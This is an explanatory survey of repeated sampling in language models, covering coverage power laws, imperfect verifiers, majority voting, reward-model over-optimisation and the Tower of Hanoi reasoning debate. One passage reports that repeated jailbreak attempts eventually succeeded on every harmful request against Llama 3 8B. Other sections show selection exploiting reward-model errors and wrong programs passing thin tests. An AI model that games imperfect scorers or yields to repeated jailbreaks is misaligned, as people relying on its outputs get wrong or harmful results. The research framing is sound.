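Sampling a cheap model several times sometimes solved more problems for less money than sampling an expensive one once. With the same software tools, five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6 per cent of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt by GPT-4o solved 24 per cent for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51. For a fixed amount of computation, the smaller Llama model had higher coverage than the larger one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests. An attempt by the smaller model takes about a ninth of the computation, so on a hard problem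 the smaller model is the better use of computation if its success rate per attempt is more than about a ninth of the larger model's.

The verifiers were not quite perfect. The tests for 34 of the SWE-bench Lite problems could give different results on different runs of the same code, though leaving these problems out did not change the trend. The CodeContests tests rejected known correct solutions to 35 of the 122 problems that had such solutions in the right programming language. One GSM8K problem had a wrong reference answer. The larger Llama model solved every other problem in that set but never this one, while the smaller model sometimes produced the same wrong number and got credit for it.

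### The coverage law

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula described most of their results:

ln c ≈ −a · k^(−b)

Here c is coverage, k is the number of attempts per problem, and a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and task. In the original formula, a includes the first minus sign. With one attempt, c = e^(−a), so a determines the initial coverage. The exponent b determines how fast coverage improves with more attempts, because each doubling of k multiplies −ln c by 2^(−b).

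A curve through the first and last SWE-bench Lite results has a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. It predicts 27 per cent coverage at five attempts, compared with the measured 29.6 per cent. The curve also shows why coverage often looks log-linear, forming nearly a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale for attempts. Each doubling of attempts adds about the same number of percentage points. The gain is 4.2 points at 15.9 per cent coverage, peaks at 5.3 points at 37 per cent, and is 4.7 points at 56 per cent.

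The curve would reach 90 per cent coverage at about 870,000 attempts per problem. At DeepSeek's price of $0.0072 an attempt, that is about $6,300 per problem, compared with $1.80 for 250 attempts. This extrapolates a two-point fit far beyond the data, so it only illustrates how expensive the last problems become if the law continues to hold.

The law fits some results badly, most clearly on the formal proofs, where the smaller Llama model's curve has a visibly different shape. The formula also cannot describe the Pythia models on CodeContests, because their coverage is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Even where the law fits reasonably well, it can be wrong at one end of the range of attempts. The constants later fitted to Pythia-160M on MATH imply 0.14 per cent coverage with one attempt, about half the measured value, and 61 per cent with 10,000 attempts, compared with the measured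 57 per cent.

Brown and colleagues also noticed that, on a logarithmic scale, the curves for models of one family had similar shapes and differed mainly by a sideways shift. Using a better model in the family is therefore roughly like multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor. If the law holds exactly, the curves can't differ only by a shift, because a shift leaves b unchanged and the fitted values of b for the Pythia models on MATH rise with model size, from 0.194 to 0.370.

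### Why average coverage improves slowly

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out that the law is surprising. Let p now stand for the chance that one complete attempt solves a given problem. If attempts are independent, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. If every SWE-bench Lite problem had the same 15.9 per cent chance per attempt, 20 attempts would have solved about 97 per cent of them, but in fact 250 attempts solved 56 per cent.

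This happens because p varies between problems. After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the problems with p far above 1/k and has probably not solved those with p far below it. The unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k, so it depends on how many very hard problems the benchmark contains.

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), so ten attempts leave about 9 per cent of problems unsolved. If every problem instead had p = 0.5, the average success rate for a single attempt would be the same, but ten attempts would leave about 0.1 per cent unsolved.

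For the general case, suppose that the density of problems near p = 0 is about C · p^(b−1), where C is a constant. When k is large, only small values of p matter, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). The unsolved share is then about

∫ C · p^(b−1) · e^(−kp) dp

Substituting u = kp gives C · k^(−b) · ∫ u^(b−1) · e^(−u) du. The integral is a constant, Γ(b), so the unsolved share is about C · Γ(b) · k^(−b). This is a power law, even though the failure chance on each problem falls exponentially. The density is flat near zero if b = 1, but b is below 1 in all the Pythia fits, so hard problems are concentrated near zero.

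Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in coverage requires a density of this form. The laws for −ln c and the unsolved share agree only when coverage is high. At 95 per cent coverage, −ln c is 0.051 and the unsolved share is 0.05, but at 56 per cent they are 0.58 and 0.44.

They checked the explanation against the Pythia results on MATH, where the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially. The explanation was almost certain to pass that test because the attempts were independent by design. Jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse, provides a better test. Other researchers had tried thousands of variations of 159 such requests. For most models, −ln of the average success rate fell as a power law, but for Llama 3 8B it fell faster. The theory explains this exception because every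 request eventually worked on that model, and no group of requests had success rates near zero.

The number of samples needed depends heavily on the exponent b. If the unsolved share falls as k^(−b), halving it takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, which is 4 times as many for b = 0.5 and 32 times as many for b = 0.2. Cutting the share to a tenth of its value takes 100 times as many samples for b = 0.5 and 100,000 times as many for b = 0.2. On a single problem with p = 0.01, by contrast, every 69 extra attempts halve the chance of failure.

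| Attempts | Failure chance, one problem with p = 0.01 | Unsolved share, k^(−0.5) | Unsolved share, k^(−0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 32% | 63% |
| 100 | 37% | 10% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 3.2% | 25% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 1% | 16% |

The power law also gives a rule for deciding when to stop. After k failures on a problem drawn at random from such a benchmark, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is about b/k. This chance falls as k grows because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. With b = 0.5, the chance after 1,000 failures is about 1 in 2,000.

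The unsolved share of a finite benchmark can't follow a power law forever. If p is small but positive on the hardest problem, the share starts to fall exponentially once k is well above 1/p. If p is zero on some problems, the share levels off instead.

### Predicting coverage from fewer samples

The same reasoning suggests a way to forecast coverage with less compute. The standard method is to measure coverage at several values of k and extend a fitted line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of p across problems and use it to calculate coverage at any k. Problems with no successes are the main difficulty, since after a hundred failures p could be 0.001 or 0.000001. Their method chooses a distribution in which the share of problems with p too small to measure matches the observed share with no successes, rather than guessing p for each of these problems.

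On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method reduced the relative error of the estimated exponent by about a factor of ten. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. The evidence from real models is weaker. On the Pythia data, the two methods gave similar exponents when both used every sample, which shows that they are consistent but doesn't test their forecasts.

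*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another method, which gives harder problems more of the sampling budget and fits a different statistical model. Its simulations compare how well this method and Schaeffer and colleagues' method predict coverage for 1,000 attempts on sets of 64 or 128 problems. Focusing on hard problems makes sense because a problem the model has already solved several times adds almost nothing to the share still unsolved after many attempts.

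Any such forecast assumes that the distribution is smooth below the smallest p the samples can measure, and it applies only to one model on one benchmark. The coverage curves here come from models released in 2024 or earlier. The derivation holds for newer models too, but their exponents could be very different, and a benchmark with no problems that are hard for a newer model would not produce a power law.

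### Spread of difficulty and depth

Diminishing returns on a benchmark don't show that the compute needed for reasoning explodes with depth, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that it does. The derivation of the power law doesn't involve depth, so a set of one-step trivia questions, some well known and others very obscure, could produce the same power law.

A cost that grows exponentially with depth can also produce a power law. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability r, so that an attempt at a problem of d steps succeeds with probability p = r^d, and suppose a share s^d of the problems have at least d steps. The share of problems with p below x is then about x^b, where b = ln s / ln r. With r = 0.9 and s = 0.95, b is about 0.49. The trivia questions and the multi-step problems could therefore have nearly identical coverage curves, even though cost grows exponentially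 with depth only for the multi-step problems.

Rapid improvement doesn't rule out exponential growth in the number of attempts needed either. If every problem in a benchmark has exactly 20 steps and r = 0.9, then p is about 0.12 for all of them, and 50 attempts solve 99.8 per cent. In a benchmark with 40 steps per problem, the same coverage takes almost nine times as many attempts. Each benchmark looks easy to finish by sampling, and the exponential growth shows only when the two are compared.

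### Answers that a model can guess

Lucky guesses also raise coverage, and they are easy to make on MATH because many of its answers are small whole numbers. The ten most common answers in its training set are 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12 and 10. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) therefore compared repeated sampling with a baseline that ignores the question. Given k attempts at any problem, the baseline submits the k most common answers from the training set.

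All the Pythia models did worse than this list on the 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues had used. Pythia-160M's rise to 57 per cent is therefore weaker evidence of hidden ability than it seemed. The list has an advantage because it draws on the training answers, but counting up from 1 did about as well for the first 100 guesses.

Yona and colleagues also read ten chains of thought in which Pythia-12B had reached the right answer, and nine contained wrong reasoning. In one of the nine, about two cyclists, the model derived 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which happened to be the correct answer. Stronger models seem less prone to reaching right answers through wrong reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains with correct answers from the smaller Llama model on GSM8K and found that more than 90 per cent were sound.

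For the larger Llama model on MATH, 1,000 samples gave 97 per cent coverage, 1,000 guesses from the list gave 73 per cent, and a mixture of 10 samples and 990 guesses gave 91 per cent. Replacing those 990 guesses with samples cut the unsolved share from 9 per cent to 3, so Yona and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that nearly all the benefit comes from the first few samples. The comparison also favours the list, because it never repeats an answer and a model often does. Still, 97 per cent coverage is weak evidence of reasoning when a fixed list gets 73 per cent. Yona and colleagues suggest reporting the improvement over guessing as a share of the largest possible improvement, which here is (97 − 73)/(100 − 73), or 89 per cent.

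On a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities, the list eventually beat all four models tested. One type of question had only 52 different answers in the training set, so a few dozen guesses covered most of them. Pass@k comparisons of a model before and after further training should include the same baseline.

These benchmarks are poor tests of whether the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the solution, because a solver can guess the answers. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, a solver that tries each in turn needs at most 100 attempts, whether the intended solution has 3 steps or 300. Guessing is much less useful for formal proofs, because the checker examines every step and the number of possible proofs grows rapidly with length. A short list of common answers can't fix a bug in a large program either. The gains on SWE-bench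 Lite and the formal proofs are therefore better evidence of what repeated sampling can do than the higher coverage on word problems.

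## Choosing among samples without a perfect verifier

Most questions have no proof checker or test suite, so a system that samples many answers has to choose the one that seems most plausible. Brown and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses. They tested three ways of choosing among the 10,000 answers that the smaller Llama 3 model had written for each MATH problem. Majority voting returns the most common answer. Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest score from a reward model, a second model trained to rate answers. The third method is a vote in which answers with higher reward scores count for more.

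Coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent when the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000. Among the three selection methods, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. With 10,000 samples, the model wrote a right answer that the system failed to return on more than half of the problems.

### Why voting settles on the commonest answer

Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* why voting stops improving. For a given problem, a model has a fixed probability of producing each possible answer. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the samples approaches its probability as the number of samples grows. The vote then picks the model's most probable answer, whether it is right or wrong.

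Suppose each sample has a 30 per cent chance of giving the right answer and a 40 per cent chance of giving one particular wrong answer, and all other answers are rare. A vote among 100 samples is then right about 11 per cent of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is right less than once in 10,000. If the leading wrong answer had a 20 per cent chance instead, a vote among 1,000 would almost always be right. In both cases, coverage (the chance that at least one sample is right) is nearly 100 per cent after 100 samples.

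On a whole benchmark, voting therefore levels off at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick measured this on 500 MATH problems, with 256 answers to each from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A single answer was right about 27 per cent of the time. Voting reached 45 per cent by about 64 samples and then barely changed, while coverage climbed to 88 per cent.

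Voting still helped a lot here. Only 20 per cent of the problems had the right answer in more than half of the samples, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where a minority of samples were right but the wrong answers were split. The paper's title is a little stronger than its data. Extra samples hurt on problems whose most common answer is wrong, but the average stayed flat. The paper also includes a calculation that 10,000 samples per problem are equivalent to only about two independent ones. This is true for estimating a model's average score on a benchmark but is irrelevant to choosing an answer.

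With a better model, voting misses fewer of the problems that at least one sample gets right. On GSM8K, with 10,000 samples per problem, the smaller Llama 3 model produced the reference answer at least once for every problem, and the larger one did so for all but one, whose reference answer was wrong. Voting scored 87 per cent with the smaller model and 97 per cent with the larger one.

Voting also limits depth more severely than a perfect verifier does. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.9, the right answer to a 37-step problem appears in about 2 per cent of samples. Suppose the most common wrong answer appears in 2 per cent of samples too. Voting can then work for up to 37 steps, given enough samples, but from 38 steps the wrong answer wins, and more samples make this more certain. With a perfect verifier, drawing enough extra samples would always make a few more steps feasible.

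### The ceiling that false positives impose

A verifier can do better than a vote because it can pick out a right answer that appears only once. But *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate verifier, which is rare in practice.

To see what an inaccurate one costs, consider a single problem. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, s the chance that the verifier accepts a correct sample, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one, called the false-positive rate. The model keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something. Each attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability ps and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. Let A be the sum of these two. The chance that the first acceptance comes on attempt k and is correct is (1 − A)^(k−1) · ps. Adding this up over every k gives ps/A, so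 the chance that the system ends with a right answer is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

More attempts cannot raise this ceiling. With p = 0.01, s = 1 and f = 0.02, it is 0.01/0.0298, or about 34 per cent. The verifier wrongly accepts only one bad answer in fifty, but the model writes 99 wrong answers for every right one, so the verifier accepts almost twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for a limited budget. With N attempts, the chance of returning a correct answer is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − A)^N. For p = 0.01 and s = 1, the results are:

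| Attempts | Perfect verifier | f = 0.001 | f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 34% |
| No limit | 100% | 91% | 34% |

With ten attempts, all three verifiers look much the same, so a small experiment says little about what will happen with a large budget.

Rejecting correct answers also matters. If f is zero, a verifier that rejects half of all correct answers only doubles the number of attempts needed. If f is positive, the ceiling depends on the ratio f/s, so halving s lowers it as much as doubling f.

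By this formula, the number of attempts doesn't grow exponentially with depth when the verifier is imperfect, because the search stops early with a wrong answer. In the 100-step example with a per-step success rate of 0.9, search with a perfect verifier takes about 38,000 attempts. A verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers (f = 0.02) accepts something after about 50 attempts, but only about one in 750 of the answers it accepts is right. For half of the accepted answers to be right, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 38,000 wrong answers. The share of wrong answers it accepts must therefore fall exponentially as the number of steps grows, which requires a better verifier, at least if wrong solutions to long problems are as hard to spot as wrong solutions to short ones.

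### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for computer programs. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks with a few unit tests each, as the verifier. They then checked whether the accepted programs were correct using HumanEval+, which adds many more tests for the same tasks. They did the same with MBPP, another set of simple tasks, and its extension MBPP+.

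The models ranged from older open ones, such as CodeGen and Vicuna, to Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command models and GPT-4o. Most generated 200 programs for each HumanEval task, and all generated at least 50 for each MBPP task. One HumanEval task is to return only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen generated a program that also converted each number to an integer. The program passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the extended tests, which included fractions.

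Models that were weaker on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests, and the relationship was close to linear across model families. Several weak models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any amount of sampling. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in this analysis, fewer than 90 per cent of the passing programs were correct.

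This qualifies the earlier result that five attempts by DeepSeek's model beat one by GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite. Brown and colleagues chose and scored programs with the same tests, so a wrong program that passed them counted as a success. They therefore could not have detected the problem that Stroebl and colleagues found.

On HumanEval+, MBPP+ and a set of competition problems, Iyengar finds that false-positive rates rise as models improve, which looks like the opposite of what Stroebl and colleagues found. He presents this as a replication, but the two papers measure different things. Iyengar measures f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 20 per cent of the time and a tenth of its wrong programs pass. Then 29 per cent of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is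 right 90 per cent of the time and 30 per cent of its wrong programs pass, only 3 per cent of its passing programs are wrong. So a strong model's mistakes may well be harder to catch even though a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong, because it makes fewer mistakes overall.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1, a wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of between 0 and 8, and no program a value of 0, and they treated computation as free. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

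Extra attempts can do harm even when they are free, because each rejection is evidence that the task is hard, and on hard tasks an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. In the paper's simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58 per cent of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.87 per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With unlimited attempts, the accepted program is correct on 96 per cent of easy tasks and 37 per cent of hard ones, or 72 per cent on average, compared with 56 per cent for a single attempt. One rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42 to 83 per cent. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt is still worthwhile on average, but a third is not.

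However, the small optimal numbers of attempts depend on the penalty for wrong programs. For the Code Llama and Command models, the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was small, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. With no penalty, more attempts never lower the expected reward. The experiments cover short tasks with thin tests and models from 2024 or earlier. They show that a ceiling exists and can be low, but a different set of tests would change it.

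Precision pooled across tasks can overstate the accuracy that resampling can reach. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines a verifier's gain as its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy on one attempt. On a single problem, accuracy does converge to the precision as the number of allowed resamples grows. But in the simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, about 84 per cent of all accepted programs are correct, while resampling each task until a program passes gives 72 per cent accuracy. The pooled figure is higher because easy tasks contribute more of the accepted programs.

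### Optimising against a reward model

A reward model scores each answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. Best-of-n returns the sample with the highest score, and with enough samples that score is near the very top of the range. The result therefore depends on how many of the highest-scoring answers are correct. A reward model can be accurate on typical answers and still be badly wrong about the highest-scoring ones.

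Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's answers are correct, 69 per cent are obviously wrong, and 1 per cent are wrong answers that the reward model rates above all the others. Best-of-n succeeds if the n answers include a correct one and none that the reward model overrates. The probability of this is 0.99^n − 0.69^n, which is 30 per cent for one answer, peaks at 88 per cent for ten, and falls to 37 per cent for a hundred and less than 1 per cent for five hundred. Researchers call such a decline over-optimisation.

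*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined how selecting answers with an imperfect reward model affects their quality. Because human ratings were too expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" scores instead. The researchers used its judgements to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As selection became stronger, the true score of the selected answers first rose and then fell.

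They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, between the answers before and after selection. This is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each one. For best-of-n there is a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of all answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n · u^(n−1), so selection multiplies an answer's likelihood by that factor. The KL divergence is the average of the factor's logarithm, ln n + (n − 1) · ln u, over the selected answers. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

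The formula is exact if no two answers have the same score. Otherwise it is an upper bound, because it also includes divergence in the random numbers used to break ties, which does not show up in the answers. As an extreme example, if a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, selection can at most make one of them certain. That is a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.7, however large n is, while the formula gives 3.6 for a hundred samples.

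The divergence grows slowly, from 1.4 for 10 samples to 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Selecting from n samples makes any answer at most n times as likely as before. If a correct solution has probability p^d, always returning it requires a divergence of d · ln(1/p). For 100 steps at p = 0.9 this is 10.5, slightly more than in Gao and colleagues' largest experiment. The required divergence therefore grows linearly with depth, and the number of samples grows exponentially. If a reward model becomes misleading beyond a certain divergence, that limits depth however many samples are drawn.

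Gao and colleagues found that the true score under best-of-n followed d(α − βd), where d now stands for the square root of the KL, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. They chose this form using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully at 60,000. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), so doubling α/β doubles d at the peak and quadruples the KL. A better reward model could therefore move the peak from about 33 samples to about 60,000, but if α stays the same, the score at the peak would only double.

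Larger reward models and more training data raised the true score, but training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement over chance. A larger answering model gained less from selection, but its score peaked at almost the same KL. The models were versions of GPT-3 and the "true" judge was itself a model, so the shape of the curve is more useful than any particular number.

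*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. It uses a judge with 70 billion parameters and reward models with between 0.6 and 4 billion. Performance grew roughly as the square root of ln M or of the KL budget, whichever was smaller, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. The fit explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. For best-of-n, the KL is about ln n, so drawing more samples stops helping once n exceeds M, up to constants. When training data is the limit, doubling performance requires quadrupling ln M, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion, so collecting more ratings is by itself a very slow way to improve selection.

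### More accurate checking

These ceilings depend on the verifier, so they can be raised, for example by using signals that a simple vote ignores. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought partway through and had the model rewrite the rest. Chains with correct answers reproduced their original answer more often than chains with wrong ones. This could help identify a correct answer that only a minority of chains reach, if those chains reproduce their answer more reliably than the chains behind the most common answer. Stroebl and colleagues found another possible signal. Incorrect programs that passed the tests followed instructions about naming and comments less often than correct programs did.

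Another approach is to combine several weak verifiers. If their mistakes were independent, three checks that each accept 2 per cent of wrong answers would together accept 8 in a million. In the 100-step example, that would raise the ceiling from about 0.1 per cent to 77 per cent. Each extra check would allow about 37 more steps, so the number of checks per sample would grow only linearly with depth, but the model would still need exponentially many samples to produce a right answer.

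However, real verifiers make the same mistakes as each other. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems were accepted by at least six of the eight language models judging them. If the judges' errors were independent, each judge would have to accept about 60 per cent of wrong answers for this to happen.

When judges share mistakes, taking a majority vote among more of them can lower the ceiling. Iyengar proves that this happens exactly when the vote raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Suppose 27 per cent of answers are right and each judge accepts a right answer 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the wrong answers are deceptive, and that each judge accepts a deceptive answer 70 per cent of the time and never accepts the other wrong answers. The ceiling is 54 per cent with one judge.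 With very many judges, the majority accepts every right answer and every deceptive one, and the ceiling falls to 48 per cent. Real judges met Iyengar's condition for a lower ceiling on the MATH problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

A stricter rule, requiring ten judges to all accept an answer, raises the ceiling in this example to 92 per cent. It also rejects two-thirds of the right answers, so the model has to write about three times as many answers. Extra computation can therefore raise the ceiling when judges accept a given wrong answer only some of the time, but it can't remove a wrong answer that every judge always accepts.

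A budget has to be divided between writing answers and checking them. In 2025, Singhi and colleagues proposed increasing the number of solutions as the 0.57th power of the budget and the number of checks per solution as the 0.39th. Ten times the budget then allows about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. Iyengar compared this and other fixed rules with a planner that first measures the error rates on a labelled sample of problems. Across public data from 26 models and 175 software agents, the planner came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. But the planner needs problems with known answers that resemble the new ones, and these are hard to find for research questions. It also adapts the division to the verifier's mistakes without reducing them.

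*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses the computation to check solutions more thoroughly. One component splits a solution into progressively smaller pieces and proposes possible errors in each. Another judges whether each proposed error is real by taking a vote, with 16 samples in the scaling experiments. Examining finer pieces can keep finding errors that an overall reading would miss. More votes only make the verdict on a given error more stable, so their benefit levels off for the same reason it does when voting on answers.

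Formal proof avoids the ceiling most completely. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as having no false positives. With f = 0, the ceiling is 100 per cent at any depth, and the number of attempts needed is again 1/(ps). That number may be enormous, but each additional attempt still improves the chance of success. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal problems into a formal language such as Lean so that proof checkers can be used on more problems.

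The translation can introduce false positives too, though. Suppose a system translates the problem afresh on each attempt, and 5 per cent of the translations state a much easier problem. If the model proves the faithful version 1 per cent of the time and the easy version half the time, only about 28 per cent of its accepted proofs are of the right statement. Fixing one translation and having an expert check it before sampling begins would solve this. The expert would only have to check the theorem's statement, which is usually far shorter than its proof.

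## Tower of Hanoi and the build-up of errors over many steps

The calculations so far depend on how many steps a solution has, and nobody can count these exactly for a mathematics problem or a software repair. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle lets an experimenter set the number. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move to the third peg, the other n − 1 disks must move to the second, and afterwards they must move back on top of the largest. The smallest number of moves M(n) is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2^n − 1.

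Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of a flawless solution. Even if the error rate per move never changes, a graph of success against the number of disks falls off a cliff:

| Disks | Moves | Flawless runs, 1 error per 100 moves | Flawless runs, 1 error per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
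| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

### Apple's puzzle experiments

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple used the puzzle to test reasoning models from early 2025. They asked each model for the complete list of moves in a single answer, without running code, and a simulator checked every move. The reasoning models were o3-mini at two levels of effort, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode. For comparison, the researchers also ran DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of R1, and Claude without thinking. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

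There were three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was almost perfect at five disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of its attempts at eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine.

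The models' reasoning at first grew longer as the puzzle got bigger. Near the point of collapse it began to get shorter, most of all in o3-mini, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far thinking can scale. But it fits poorly with an explosion in computation, because a solver whose search is growing exponentially ought to run out of tokens.

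Twenty-five attempts are also too few to distinguish a zero probability of success from a small one. At one error per 100 moves, a model would solve a nine-disk puzzle about once in 170 attempts, so 25 failures in a row would be the normal result.

However, a constant error rate does not fit the detailed results. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. If half of all runs had failed by move 45 at a constant rate, only about 62 per cent of five-disk runs would succeed, but Claude solved nearly all of them. Claude also sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks, even though it got more than 100 moves right with ten. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disk solution are exactly the ten-disk solution, so something about the larger puzzle, rather than harder moves, made the model less reliable from the start.

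Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting at which a model always writes its most probable next token. It still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. The resampling formula exaggerates the cost if the right step is always the one the model rates most probable, but here it was not. In Blocks World, R1 failed completely on four blocks at temperature zero but solved 44.1 per cent with ordinary random sampling, so the randomness that people blame for errors also let the model avoid errors it made when it always wrote the most probable token.

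### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of his objections was that the answers were too long to write down. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the twelve-disk solution but not the thirteen-disk one. Commenters pointed out that an earlier version of his calculation relied on the wrong assumption that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning. That version had put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse.

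Lawsen accepted that most of the collapses came well below the corrected limit. He suggested that models stop early because their answers look too long, and cited one that had stopped "to avoid making this too long". That may happen in some runs, but it doesn't explain a wrong move a fifth of the way through a 255-move solution. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks and still reported a collapse at around eight disks.

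His other main objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, and the original paper counted these impossible puzzles as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, states that a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across, while a boat for four can carry any number. It therefore retested only solvable cases.

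With a four-seat boat, the puzzle is almost trivial. Two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back and fetches the next, and no actor is ever without an agent. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues removed all instances with six or more pairs.

Models failed at River Crossing even with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings. Claude typically made its first mistake by the fourth. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of possible arrangements of n pairs and a boat as 2^(2n+1), so three pairs have only 128, many of which break the rules. Yet a model that made 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi still failed at this much smaller search. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. Whatever the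 reason, the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles.

The Apple paper's most surprising result is that giving the models an algorithm did not help. Their accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size with or without it, on both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. But the Tower of Hanoi algorithm was a recursive program, and following it by hand means keeping track of a stack of unfinished calls as well as the disks. The Checker Jumping program tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. Following it faithfully means carrying out a search, which can take many more steps than the solution.

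Lawsen instead asked several models to write a short function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he could afford only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this misses the point, because they wanted to know whether models can carry out long sequences of steps themselves.

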